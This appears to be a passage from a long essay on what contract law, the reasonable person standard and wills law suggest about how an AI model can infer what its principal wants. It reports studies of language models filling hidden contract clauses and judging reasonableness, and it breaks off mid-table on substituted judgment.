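Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguished learning community norms from learning what an individual prefers. An assistant can learn from community norms not to lie to a hotel or book a room in a stranger's name, but those norms are much less help in deciding whether this traveller would pay $1,000 to sleep near a racetrack. Implied terms in contract law have the same weakness, because a court usually finds them by considering what reasonable people in the parties' position would expect. Assistants now take instructions in ordinary language and have learned a great deal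 about ordinary expectations from their training. This makes them much better able to avoid the vase than the robots of 2018, though a principal's personal wishes are still harder to work out.

### Predicting a clause that researchers had hidden

Many contract scholars have assumed that the rest of a contract is weak evidence about a term it omits, which would leave judges to rely mostly on default rules and policy. Arbel and Hoffman tested that assumption in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took three contracts from American court files, hid a negotiated clause in each, and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle.

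- A rapper cancels a show after a fall. The hidden clause lets his booking agency keep its commission unless the agency's own gross negligence caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hires lawyers and a day later accepts $60,000 directly from the employer. The hidden clause entitles the lawyers to their full percentage fee.
- A tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause makes the company pay for stock that the supplier holds because of a forecast.

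Readers saw the rest of the contract and picked one of four outcomes, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time. The 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice, reached about 59%. Six AI models averaged 88.3% over 20 runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70%. Arbel and Hoffman used the same six models throughout the project because newer ones might have been exposed to news of it. Developers have since released newer models.

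Legal experience helped in the cases of the rapper and the injured worker but hurt in the bottle case, where lawyers did worse than the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company had to pay only for bottles it had ordered in a signed purchase order. These parties had made a different arrangement, although the one the lawyers assumed is sensible and common.

Anyone who answered the main question correctly then got a second question about the details of the hidden clause. About 26% of the human readers answered both correctly, compared with 54% of the models and 6% expected by chance. But in the bottle dispute, 84 model runs correctly decided that the tea company had to pay, and all of them then chose the wrong price. The clause let the supplier charge either the current market price or the cost of raw materials plus storage. All but three runs picked the price listed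 at the start of the contract, which was easy to find but did not apply. People did far better on the price question.

The researchers ran two further tests to find out where the models' success came from. When they rewrote each contract to favour the other side, keeping the same questions and answers, accuracy fell to 60%. When they gave the models only the contract's title, accuracy was 68%. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models' predictions did change in response to the rewritten contracts, but not enough.

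The 68% figure averages very different results. Without the contract, the models did no worse on the lawyers' fee or the bottles, presumably because those deals resembled many others, but they fell almost to chance on the rapper's commission.

Three contracts are too few to generalise from, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the exercise with 119 commercial agreements filed with the American securities regulator, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. Memory does not explain the result, because the two models with published training cutoff dates did as well on the 112 agreements too recent to be in their training data as they did on all 119.

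Results on another 145 agreements were less impressive. The models had to give a yes-or-no answer about who should win, and they could often get it right from a description of the dispute alone. Among disputes that were hard to decide without the contract, seeing it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance.

### When the parties wanted something unusual

Across the 119 agreements, the models were most accurate on standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and least accurate on clauses that lawyers tend to negotiate individually, such as promises to cover the other side's losses (61%). They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or market default, and 59.8% of the time when it didn't. Arbel and Hoffman call this difference only suggestive, because they had an AI model decide which clauses counted as usual and experts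 might classify some differently.

A score of 59.8% on the unusual clauses is still an achievement, because a model that recited the standard term would have scored close to zero. The models must have used evidence elsewhere in the document that these parties wanted something different. They also did about as well on these clauses as the lawyers did on the original three contracts, although the two sets of questions are not directly comparable.

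But the overall accuracy of 87% is misleading for anyone who wants something unusual. The published percentages imply that about 97 of the 119 clauses were usual and 22 were unusual. Those 22 account for nearly 60% of the errors. The error rate would be about one clause in 16 for people with typical wishes and two in five for people with unusual ones.

Checking one model against another gives limited protection, because the models tended to make mistakes on the same contracts. The 15 hardest contracts produced about three-quarters of all the errors, and all six models failed on the same five. Each of those five had a clause that reversed a conventional default. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent.

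Agreement between the models was still informative. All six gave the same answer for 89 contracts, and that answer was right for 87 of them. In the two they got wrong, the parties had departed from the usual term. Someone with unusual wishes therefore cannot count on the models to disagree when the answer is wrong.

If assistants behave similarly, they will misread people with unusual wishes the most, especially when the instructions are short. A traveller might want the shabby hotel beside the track because the family has always stayed there. An assistant that isn't told this is in much the same position as the models that were given only the title of the rapper's contract. Most models could predict his agency's commission once they had the rest of the document. A principal with ordinary tastes can say less and still be understood. This extrapolates from commercial contracts, which are long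 and carefully drafted, to personal requests, which usually are not.

Arbel and Hoffman are wary of using their method on people outside the majority. They mention a case where an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disagreed about whether his Passover engagement required the hotel to hold a second Seder, the ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform Jews follow different practices, and a prediction from the text alone could easily miss that. For one-off deals like this, they would want the parties to have agreed beforehand to the use of AI.

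### Is there a right answer to predict?

The experiment was partly a reply to critics of Arbel and Hoffman's earlier proposal that courts use language models to help read contracts. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had objected that no experiment could show whether such a method gives correct results, because legal meaning, unlike arithmetic, has no accessible "ground truth", an independent record of what is correct. Surveys show what other people think the words mean, judicial opinions show what a judge thought, and the parties themselves are unreliable witnesses once they are in a dispute.

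Hiding a clause avoids much of this difficulty, since the researchers know what the parties wrote. This method has produced the best evidence so far that readers, human or artificial, can work out the content of a missing term from the rest of a document. Someone still has to interpret the hidden clause, though, to decide which answer is correct. The bottle clause covered stock held because of a forecast, but it also mentioned stock held for more than three months. One of the answers counted as wrong was that the tea company had to pay because the supplier had stored the bottles for so long. Arbel and Hoffman explain why they prefer the answer based on the forecast, but they concede that the other was tempting and that the clause's grammar is awkward.

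A term that the parties once wrote may also leave more clues in the rest of the contract than one they never wrote. Another section of the rapper's contract stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. That sentence nearly reveals the answer, although only 32% of the public found it. A real gap might come with no such sentence, because the parties would have had no reason to refer to a term that did not exist.

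Arbel and Hoffman see arguments both for and against real gaps being harder to predict than hidden clauses. People tend to write down what is not obvious and leave out what is, which would make the hidden clauses harder. But models have seen huge numbers of written clauses in training, and the gaps that reach a court may be the difficult ones, since parties who can predict the result usually settle.

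The design also excludes gaps that exist because the parties could not agree on how to fill them. Both sides had agreed to every hidden clause, so a shared answer always existed. A model would presumably still make a confident prediction if the parties had never agreed, and the experiment cannot show whether anything in its answer would reveal this.

Partly for this reason, Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can challenge, with the model and prompt disclosed. They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract and run it before signing, so that both can see how it would fill each gap. Fewer gaps should then go unnoticed. Any remaining silence would still be ambiguous, because a party who says nothing after seeing the prediction may accept it, or may dislike it but not want to reopen negotiations.

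## The reasonable person as a standard of meaning and conduct

The reasonable person is an imaginary figure who appears in almost every area of law, and whose expectations courts often use to fill gaps in contracts. Judges use the figure as a standard of conduct, to decide how carefully people must act, and as a standard of meaning, to decide what people's words and behaviour conveyed to others. Only the standard of meaning helps a court work out what someone wanted, and courts sometimes apply it knowing that that person may have wanted something else.

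### How carefully someone should have acted

The standard of conduct goes back to *Vaughan v Menlove*, an 1837 English case. As Rane (2024) recounts in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, and his neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire. Menlove said he would chance it and built a chimney inside the stack. The stack caught fire anyway and burned the neighbour's property. Menlove argued that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee the danger. The court held him to the care of "a man of ordinary prudence" and made him pay.

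Menlove may have been telling the truth about his abilities, but that made no difference, because his neighbour was just as badly off whether the fire came from stupidity or indifference. A judge could believe him and still rule against him, so the outcome is very weak evidence of what was in his mind.

In an American case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the required level of care as a formula. A person is careless not to take a precaution if:

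B < P × L

Here B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, moving a haystack to a safe place costs £5, and leaving it creates a 10% chance of a fire that would do £300 of damage. The expected loss of £30 is greater than the £5 cost, so a reasonable owner would move the haystack.

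### What a listener would have understood

In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), the Missouri Court of Appeals applied the standard of meaning to a short conversation. Charles Embry's employment contract had run out on 15 December. Eight days later he told the company's president that he would stop work at once unless he got a contract for another year. The president answered, "Go ahead, you're all right," and told him not to worry. Embry stayed, and the company later dismissed him.

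The president said he had only meant to put the question off. The trial court had made the case depend on whether both men intended to make a contract. The appeals court held that this was a mistake, because a reasonable person in Embry's place would have taken the answer as a yes.

The best-known American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia decided in 1954. W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking in a restaurant in December 1952 when Zehmer wrote on a bill that he would sell Lucy his 471.6-acre farm for $50,000. Zehmer's wife at first refused to sign. According to Quimbee's *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a case summary for law students, she signed after Zehmer whispered to her that it was a joke. Neither of them told Lucy, who offered $5 to close the deal. Zehmer then told him it was a joke.

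Lucy raised the money and sued for the farm. Zehmer testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and was bluffing to make Lucy admit he didn't have $50,000 (Richman and Schmelzer, *When Money Grew on Trees*). The court upheld the sale, judging Zehmer's intention by his "outward expression" rather than any "secret and unexpressed intention".

One reason for this approach is that other people act on what they hear. Embry had threatened to leave immediately, and he gave up the chance to look for another job because of the president's answer. If a private reservation could undo an agreement, nobody could safely rely on a promise. The other reason is that private intentions are hard to prove. Once Lucy demanded the farm, Zehmer had a strong motive to say he had been joking, whether or not it was true, and the only person who could support his story was his wife.

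The standard also protects speakers from far-fetched readings. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, the plaintiff tried to claim a $23 million Harrier fighter jet because a television commercial showed one as a prize for collecting Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have understood the commercial as an offer, and an appeals court agreed.

People usually mean what they appear to mean, so an objective reading is often a good estimate of what someone wanted. When appearance and intention come apart, though, a court follows the appearance, even if it believes the speaker. It does so to protect the listener. This reason is much weaker between a principal and an assistant. A traveller who types "best hotel" and means the cheapest has not led the assistant to give anything up, and the assistant loses nothing by learning what the traveller really meant. (A human agent who reasonably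 misunderstands a principal does have something to lose, and agency law takes account of that.)

### Average, ideal or a mixture?

Judges and scholars disagree about whether the reasonable person is an average person or a model one. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct". Critics reply that average people can be careless. Rane points out that the average driver may occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable one would not. In a 2004 case about a 17-year-old, Justice Stephen Breyer mocked taking "average" literally, saying that a court need not pretend the boy was the statistically average person, a married, working, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree.

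Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". In the largest of three experiments, 217 people recruited online gave figures for 13 quantities that matter in law, such as the interest rate on a loan or the number of days taken to accept a contract. One group estimated the average figure, another the ideal, and a third the reasonable one. A fourth group estimated the legally reasonable figure after reading about how juries use the idea.

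The mean reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, with or without the legal context. Chance would produce about four. For the delay before a criminal trial, for example, people put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable figure at ten. Two smaller experiments, with 48 and 59 people, used 20 mostly everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. The reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 17 in one experiment and 18 in the other.

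Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a mixture of what people do and what they should do. The ideal seems to matter more, at least for legal quantities. When people in the largest experiment judged what was reasonable without the legal context, the ideal figures alone explained 98% of the variation between quantities, and adding the averages raised this only to 99%. Because the results are group means, they would look much the same if some people took "reasonable" to mean average and others took it to mean ideal, with nobody mixing the two.

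In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) varied the facts of four accident stories. The 99 participants judged someone much more negligent for skipping a precaution that 90% of people take than for skipping one that 10% take. Whether the precaution was worth its cost, which is what Hand's formula depends on, made little difference. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) finds that more recent evidence still favours a mixture over either a cost-benefit calculation or a demanding moral test.

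A standard that mixes what people do with what they should do may suit a jury, but it is poorly suited to predicting what someone wants. If people think travellers spend too much on hotels, the budget they consider reasonable will be lower than what travellers actually spend. An assistant guessing a stranger's budget would then do better to start from actual spending.

### Whose idea of reasonable?

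Critics have long objected that the reasonable person has the outlook of whichever group dominates the law. Jewel (2019) argues that the reasonable man's "reason" has historically been used to justify inequality, and describes him as a male, a disciplinarian father and a judge. The legal scholar Mayo Moran wrote in 2003 that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". Other scholars have suggested that men and women may disagree about when a mistake about sexual consent is reasonable, and that Black and white people may judge a police stop differently.

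Patel and colleagues found clear group differences in people's answers to only three of their 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. Men gave higher figures than women for a loan's interest rate and for the price of a permit to hold a demonstration, and people with a bachelor's degree gave higher figures for lawyers' fees than people without one. This is weak evidence against the objection, because only about a quarter of the participants were not white, and the questions called for a number, such as the length of a traffic stop, without describing who was involved or what happened.

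The standard's defenders reply that courts can fit it to a person's situation. The first American Restatement of Torts (1934) measured conduct against that of a reasonable man "under like circumstances" and made an exception for children. When an advertisement targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the Federal Trade Commission considers its effect on "a reasonable member of that group". Judge Wood might have done something similar in the Pepsi case, since the commercial targeted teenagers.

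Fitting the standard to groups does not fully answer the objection. The philosopher Susan Dimock argues that even "the reasonable woman" is too general. But each added trait makes the standard more subjective. A reasonable person with Menlove's limited intelligence might well have built the same haystack, and his neighbour would then have had no protection. Courts judging conduct therefore have to stop adding traits at some point. An assistant working out what its principal wants has no such reason to stop, and should use any relevant fact it may properly consult.

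### Measuring AI systems against the standard

Rane proposed in 2024 that AI researchers make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal. Researchers at the time mostly counted a model's mistakes, and Rane wanted them to also study what kind of mistakes it made, including whether a person could understand them and limit the damage. The paper reported no experiments, and Rane doubted that a few numerical scores could capture reasonableness. Rane also warned that standards of reasonableness may not transfer between places. An American-built anti-poaching system used around an African wildlife reserve might not distinguish poachers from a farmer shooting a predator to protect livestock.

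In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) reran three studies of human judgment on AI models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the studies, Arbel varied the facts at random and checked whether the models' answers moved in the same direction as people's, because asking a model to define reasonableness would mostly test whether it had memorised legal textbooks. Each scenario ran in a fresh session, so a model could not adjust one answer to match another. In the main version of each test, the models played particular people, such as a 61-year-old homeowner who leaned Democrat.

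One test repeated Jaeger's accident stories with seven models. Another used a study by the law professor Roseanna Sommers with eight models. In the study, a customer buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is, selling a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the shop assistant falsely says that the purchase will earn points.

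| What the answers measured | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blame for skipping a precaution that 90% take, compared with one that 10% take (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Extra blame for skipping a precaution that was worth its cost (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| How much the lie about points mattered to the customer (1 to 7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much the lie about the product mattered to the customer (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
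| How far the customer consented despite the lie about points (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How far the customer consented despite the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |

The models reproduced some surprising patterns in people's judgments. Six of the seven gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as people did, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. People also thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet saw more consent in that case. Seven of the eight models matched people's judgments on each comparison.

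The models often got the size of the effects wrong. Common practice affected their answers about twice as much as it affected people's, and they found much less consent than people did in both versions of the sale. Arbel guesses that safety training makes them cautious about consent. He concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters.

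The third test described a customer who is promised no fees and then finds a $2.99 charge per payment in the fine print. All eight models rated a court as likely to enforce the fee, gave a lower rating to whether the customer had consented to it, and gave the lowest rating to its fairness. Ordinary people and a comparison group with legal training both produced the same ranking, so it doesn't show which group the models resemble more. On the scores themselves, five models were closer to ordinary people and three to the legally trained group, a split that could easily arise by chance.

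All three human studies had already been published, and Arbel acknowledges that he cannot fully rule out that the models learned the results in training. Even a perfect match would not settle whether courts should use such answers. *Generative Misinterpretation* objects that fluent text needs "something more" to become a legitimate act of legal interpretation, and that supporters have not explained what that is. Arbel makes the fairly modest proposal that judges consult simulated people much as they consult a dictionary, to check a hunch about what the public thinks.

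Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were mostly within the human range, but several favoured the government or companies. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. The median person thought a carmaker should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5%. The models' overall pattern of answers was also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The questions were not designed to detect political leanings.

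### Where the standard helps an assistant

Ordinary expectations give an assistant a starting guess about what a principal it has never dealt with wants, but to decide whether to ask, it also needs to know how much people vary. A model's own sense of what is reasonable can mislead it about that variation. When Patel and colleagues asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly every model answer was 24 hours, while people's answers varied much more. An assistant that relied on the agreement among model answers would see no need to ask.

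The standard is more directly useful for checking what an assistant writes to other people. Someone who receives a message can usually judge it only by its words and the circumstances, as Embry had to judge the president's answer. Rane reports that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up and given to customers. If an assistant tells a hotelier "that works for us" while its principal is still comparing prices, the hotelier may reasonably think the room is sold. Language models are well suited to predicting how an ordinary reader will take a message. Arbel describes them as having a "majoritarian bent", meaning they tend towards common views.

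Arbel also notes that general models struggle to simulate specific individuals, and a reasonable person is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular one. If Zehmer was telling the truth, his wife knew that he didn't want to sell the farm, because he had told her so. Lucy had only the signed bill and what he had seen and heard that evening. An assistant that can read its principal's messages and notes is often in the wife's position. It should use that private evidence to work out what its principal wants, and warn him that other people will go by what he signs and what they see and hear from him.

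## How courts find the intention behind a will

A court interpreting a will has to find only what one person subjectively intended, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Estate of Duke* (2015). Nobody bargained for the gifts, so there is usually no one like Embry who relied on the words and needs protection. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who said he had been joking still had to sell his farm, but California courts will hear evidence that someone signed a will as a joke, and if they believe it, the document is not a will.

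A will takes effect only when the testator, the person who makes it, dies, and the testator can revoke it until then. By the time people dispute what the will means, the testator, who would be the best witness, is dead. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reform for England and Wales, notes in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that a court may not examine a will until decades after it was signed. Many testators write their wills without professional help. Courts therefore have good reason to look beyond the words for what the testator wanted, but much of the evidence comes from people who stand to inherit.

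### Signatures, capacity and pressure

The formal requirements in England and Wales have hardly changed since the Wills Act 1837. A will must be in writing. The testator must sign it, intending it to have legal effect, in the presence of at least two witnesses, who then sign it too. A gift to a witness or a witness's spouse fails, because the witnesses may later have to give independent evidence. California has similar rules but needs no witnesses if the signature and the main provisions are in the testator's handwriting.

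The *Duke* court listed four purposes for these formalities, drawing on the law professors John Langbein and Lawrence Waggoner. A signed document preserves evidence of what the testator wanted. The ceremony shows the testator that the decision is serious, and it makes deception harder. A standard form lets courts handle most estates cheaply.

A signed will can be invalid if the testator didn't understand it. Under *Banks v Goodfellow*, an 1870 English case, a testator must be able to understand what a will does, what property they have, and who has a claim on it. A delusion or mental disorder must not have influenced the gifts. The test doesn't require the will to be fair, since the law leaves people free to choose who inherits.

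Courts use the doctrine of undue influence to decide whether a choice in a will was the testator's own. A daughter may plead with her father and persuade him to leave her the house, but the gift is invalid if she wears him down until he gives in without being convinced. The challenger has to prove the undue influence, usually with only circumstantial evidence, because the pressure happened in private and the father is dead.

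The Law Commission thinks this is too difficult. It wants courts to be able to infer undue influence from reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as the daughter's hold over her father and her part in preparing the will. Whoever defends the will would then have to show that it probably reflected the father's free wishes. In practice, the daughter would often have to provide the explanation, because she knows most about what happened.

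### From plain meaning to probable intent

The strictest way to read a valid will is to apply its plain meaning and ignore all other evidence of what the testator wanted. This keeps out made-up evidence, but it can defeat the wishes of a testator who used words in an unusual way.

The "armchair" rule lets the court consider the testator's circumstances. *Construction and Interpretation of Wills* recounts that the court in *Boyes v Cook* (1880) said a judge should sit in the testator's armchair, meaning that the judge should take account of the people and property the testator knew. In one Californian case, a woman left everything to the "Broude Trust Fund". She used "Broude Trust" as a name for her brothers and sisters, so the court gave them the estate.

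Courts are more cautious about direct evidence of intention, such as a friend's report of what the testator wanted. The New Law Journal's *Wills* (2014) explains that in England, a 1982 statute admits such evidence only if part of the will is meaningless or its language is ambiguous, either on its face or in light of the circumstances. Otherwise, English courts interpret a will much as they interpret a contract and disregard what the testator privately intended.

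That approach doesn't fit wills well. Wilberforce Chambers, a group of English barristers, points out that contract cases since *Arnold v Britton* have kept closer to the text, which raises the question of whether courts should read wills the same way. A will has no other party to protect, so the better reason for excluding the friend's report is that it may be false or mistaken.

New Jersey's doctrine of probable intent goes furthest. In *Engle v. Siegel* (1977), the state's highest court allowed judges to use outside evidence and "common human impulses" to decide what the testator would probably have wanted in an unforeseen situation. This resembles the hypothetical bargain in contract law, but the judge has to imagine only one person's choice. It carries a similar risk, because a judge may attribute ordinary impulses to someone who did not share them.

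### Excusing defects and correcting mistakes

Sometimes the testator's wishes are clear but the will was not properly signed or witnessed. Solicitors Journal's *Law reform body proposes giving courts 'dispensing powers' in will disputes* mentions *Re Groffman*, an English case from the late 1960s. Groffman asked two friends to witness his will, and each signed it separately. The judge was satisfied that the document contained Groffman's wishes but had to reject it because he had never signed it or acknowledged his signature with both witnesses present.

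Section 2-503 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt, lets a court treat a defective document as a valid will if clear and convincing evidence shows that the dead person intended it to be one. California's narrower version excuses only defects in witnessing.

Section 2-805 of the same code lets a court correct mistakes in a will's content, even if the wording is unambiguous, when clear and convincing evidence establishes both the mistake and what the testator intended. The mistake may be in how the testator expressed a wish or in a belief that led to it, as when someone leaves nothing to a son because of a false report that he is dead.

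English courts can correct ("rectify") a will if the error was clerical or the drafter misunderstood the testator's instructions. They cannot do so if the drafter chose the words deliberately but misunderstood their legal effect. The Law Commission wants to allow correction in that case too, because the will equally fails to carry out the testator's intentions.

### The wrong will and the missing clause

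In 1999, Alfred and Maureen Rawlings made matching wills. Each left everything to the other or, if the other had already died, to Terry Marley, whom they treated as a son. Their solicitor accidentally gave each of them the other's will, and they signed them. Nobody noticed the mistake until after Alfred died in 2006, three years after Maureen. According to Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Marley v Rawlings & anr* (2014), his estate was worth £70,000, and his two sons would inherit it if he had no valid will.

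The High Court and the Court of Appeal ruled for the sons, although nobody doubted what the couple had wanted. Regan, in *Common sense or a slippery slope*, quotes Lady Justice Black, who distinguished a testator's will that contains errors from a document that is not the testator's will at all. In her view, this document could not be Alfred's will because he had never meant to sign it.

In *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Lord Neuberger held that a "clerical error" could include a mistake in routine office work, such as handing someone the wrong document. The court could therefore rectify the will by replacing its text with that of the will Alfred had meant to sign, and Marley inherited. Goodwin and Granger (2015), in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, observe that rectification can now also make valid a will that would otherwise fail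 the formal requirements.

*Estate of Duke* is harder because the testator may never have thought about his wife dying before him. In 1984, Irving Duke, then 72, handwrote a will that left everything to his wife, Beatrice, who was 58. If they died "at the same moment", half would go to City of Hope in memory of his sister and half to the Jewish National Fund in memory of his parents. He left his brother one dollar and disinherited everyone else. Beatrice died in 2002, and Irving died five years later without naming anyone to inherit in her place.

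His sister's two sons claimed the estate as his closest heirs. The clause disinheriting them did not help the charities, because in California such a clause cannot stop relatives from inheriting property that the will fails to give away. The charities offered evidence that Irving had wanted them to inherit if Beatrice was no longer alive. The lower courts refused to consider it because they found the will unambiguous. The Court of Appeal thought Irving had meant the charities to inherit, but considered itself bound by *Estate of Barnes* (1965).

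In *Barnes*, a woman left everything to her husband, or to her nephew if the couple died within two weeks of each other. Her husband died years before she did. The court refused to give the nephew the estate because she might have chosen someone else after her husband's death. Guessing what she wanted would be "forbidden conjecture".

The Supreme Court of California changed the rule in *Duke* and allowed courts to correct an unambiguous will. Before the charities could inherit, they still had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that when Irving wrote the will he specifically intended them to inherit whenever Beatrice was not alive to do so. If he had thought only about dying before her or at the same time, the will expressed his intention correctly. His mistake would then have been failing to update it, which the new rule does not correct.

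This condition is hard on people who make a natural oversight. Irving was 14 years older than his wife and may never have imagined outliving her. That would explain the missing clause, but it would also mean he had no specific intention for a court to restore. The judges left open whether a court could ever act on what a testator would have wanted if they had known of a mistake.

The table gives the likely result under each method, assuming the court accepts the paper Alfred signed as his will. The first and third results for Irving follow the lower courts' decisions, and most of the others are estimates.

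| Method | Alfred Rawlings's estate | Irving Duke's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | Sons, because the text makes no sense as a husband's will | Nephews, because no clause covers Beatrice dying first |
| Armchair rule | Probably Marley, because the matching wills reveal the mix-up | Unclear, because the gifts favour the charities but Irving had years to rewrite the will |
| Outside evidence only for ambiguity | Marley, because parts of the text are meaningless | Nephews, because the courts found no ambiguity |
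| Probable intent | Marley | Probably the charities |
| Correction on clear and convincing evidence | Marley | The charities, but only with proof of a specific intention in 1984 |

Every method except plain meaning probably gets Alfred's wishes right, because his intended will existed and named Marley. The methods give different results for Irving because no known document records what he wanted to happen if Beatrice died first.

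### What the law assumes when the will is silent

Someone who dies without a valid will is intestate, and the law divides the estate among the surviving family. Like the majoritarian defaults in contract law, these rules are largely a guess at what most people would want, and the guess has not always been good. In 1978, Mary Louise Fellows, Rita Simon and William Rau published a telephone survey of 750 people in five American states. Most wanted a surviving spouse to receive everything, even if the couple had children, but many states at the time gave the children a large share.

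Survey respondents were less willing to leave everything to the spouse if there were children from an earlier marriage. The Uniform Probate Code now follows a similar pattern, giving the spouse the whole estate if all the children belong to both of them, but less if either has children with someone else. The survey is old and asked about imagined deaths, so it is better evidence of broad preferences than of what any particular person would put in a will.

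Intestacy rules work worst for unusual families. In England, an unmarried partner inherits nothing automatically, however long the couple lived together. Irving's case is more extreme, because the rules would have given his heirs everything even though he had written that he wanted to disinherit them.

Lawmakers also have to guess how major life changes should affect an existing will. In England and under the Uniform Probate Code, divorce normally cancels gifts to the former spouse and leaves the rest of the will in force. Few people would object to this rule, and anyone who still wants to provide for a former spouse can say so in a new will.

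In England and Wales, marriage normally revokes an earlier will completely, and the Law Commission heard that most people don't know this. Someone who marries late in life may unintentionally disinherit the children of a first marriage. The rule may also encourage predatory marriages, in which someone marries a vulnerable person for an inheritance. Making a will requires more mental capacity than getting married, so the victim may revoke a will by marrying and then be unable to make another. The Law Commission recommends abolishing the rule.

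If a will leaves a niece "my house in Leeds" and the testator later sells it, the gift fails. Lawyers call this ademption, as the Gazette's *The Law Commission publishes recommendations to reform the law of wills* explains. The testator may have wanted her to have whatever house he owned, or may have sold it knowing that she would get nothing. The Uniform Probate Code favours the first explanation and can give her a house he bought as a replacement.

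### How strict should courts be?

Strict formal requirements defeat some genuine wishes. Brook notes in *To Dispense or Not to Dispense?* that there is no count of the wills that fail for breaking these requirements in England and Wales. The cases that reach court are a poor sample, because a family that learns a will is invalid may accept the result.

Lenient rules could lead courts to admit forged wills, or to enforce wishes that a judge has imagined. The Law Commission reports that forgery and fraud are not unusual in disputes over wills. A high standard of proof may not keep out weak cases. South Australia was early to let courts excuse formal defects, and at first it required proof beyond reasonable doubt. Langbein reviewed the first decade of cases and found that the courts had excused every witnessing defect, even though some of the evidence arguably fell short of that standard. Most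 of those defects may have been harmless, but the record doesn't show that the standard did much to restrain judges.

Irving's nephews argued that correcting clear wills would encourage lawsuits. The court replied that California judges were already hearing outside evidence to decide whether wills were ambiguous, and were sometimes using "interpretation" to rewrite them. The results were inconsistent, so the strict rule against correcting clear wills gave families little certainty. In one case, a testator named a friend as executor but did not say who should inherit, and the court considered evidence that she wanted the friend to have everything. In another, the drafter left out a gift to the testator's spouse, and the court refused to hear evidence of the mistake.

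The Law Commission's report of 16 May 2025 recommends giving courts the power to accept a formally invalid will. A court could consider any record the testator made, including electronic documents and video or sound recordings. It would have to find that the record shows the person's clear and genuine intentions and that these remained unchanged until death. A text message could count but a purely spoken statement could not, according to *Dispensing powers and the potential impact on practice* from Today's Wills and Probate. The Law Commission accepts that the power would create some uncertainty, but it has seen no disproportionate rise in litigation in Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which have similar powers.

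Parliament has not yet enacted any of this. In October 2026, a House of Lords committee complained that the government seemed to be putting no energy into the subject (Rose, *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction*, 2026). The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, replied that work was "actively progressing" and that the government would publish its formal response as soon as possible. Rose later called this the strongest sign yet that the government plans reform (*Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, 2026).

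### Settled decisions and passing remarks

Wills law requires strong proof for some corrections partly because the testator can no longer object. An AI assistant can usually ask its principal, whose answer is better evidence than anything a probate court has. But suppose the traveller to Speedway is on a long flight without internet, and the last room is about to sell out. The assistant then needs much stronger evidence that the traveller would want the room if it is nonrefundable than if the traveller can cancel it on landing.

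The assistant also has to separate decisions from passing remarks. A former California statute excluded a testator's spoken statements about his or her intentions. The state's courts applied it to "fugitive utterances", meaning casual comments, but not to specific instructions about who should inherit. "I'd love to see the 500 one day", in a message to a friend, is a casual comment. A race ticket for 30 May is much better evidence of a decision, although the traveller may have changed plans since buying it. Under the Law Commission's test, the assistant would also have to check that the wish has lasted.

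A confirmation screen, like a signature, can make the principal stop and think before an irreversible step. But Alfred Rawlings signed the wrong will even in front of witnesses. So if a traveller has asked for a quiet hotel and then approves a room beside the track, the assistant should point out the conflict before it pays.

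## Substituted judgment for people who cannot decide

A will takes effect after its author dies, but people who lose the capacity to decide, perhaps through dementia or an accident, can still be helped or harmed, and someone has to make choices about their money, home and medical care. Lawyers call this person a surrogate. Surrogates are usually relatives, but friends, guardians and judges can also fill the role. They follow one of four standards, depending on the law that applies.

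| Standard | How the surrogate decides |
|---|---|
| Advance directive | Follows instructions the person gave while capable, such as a living will that lists treatments to refuse |
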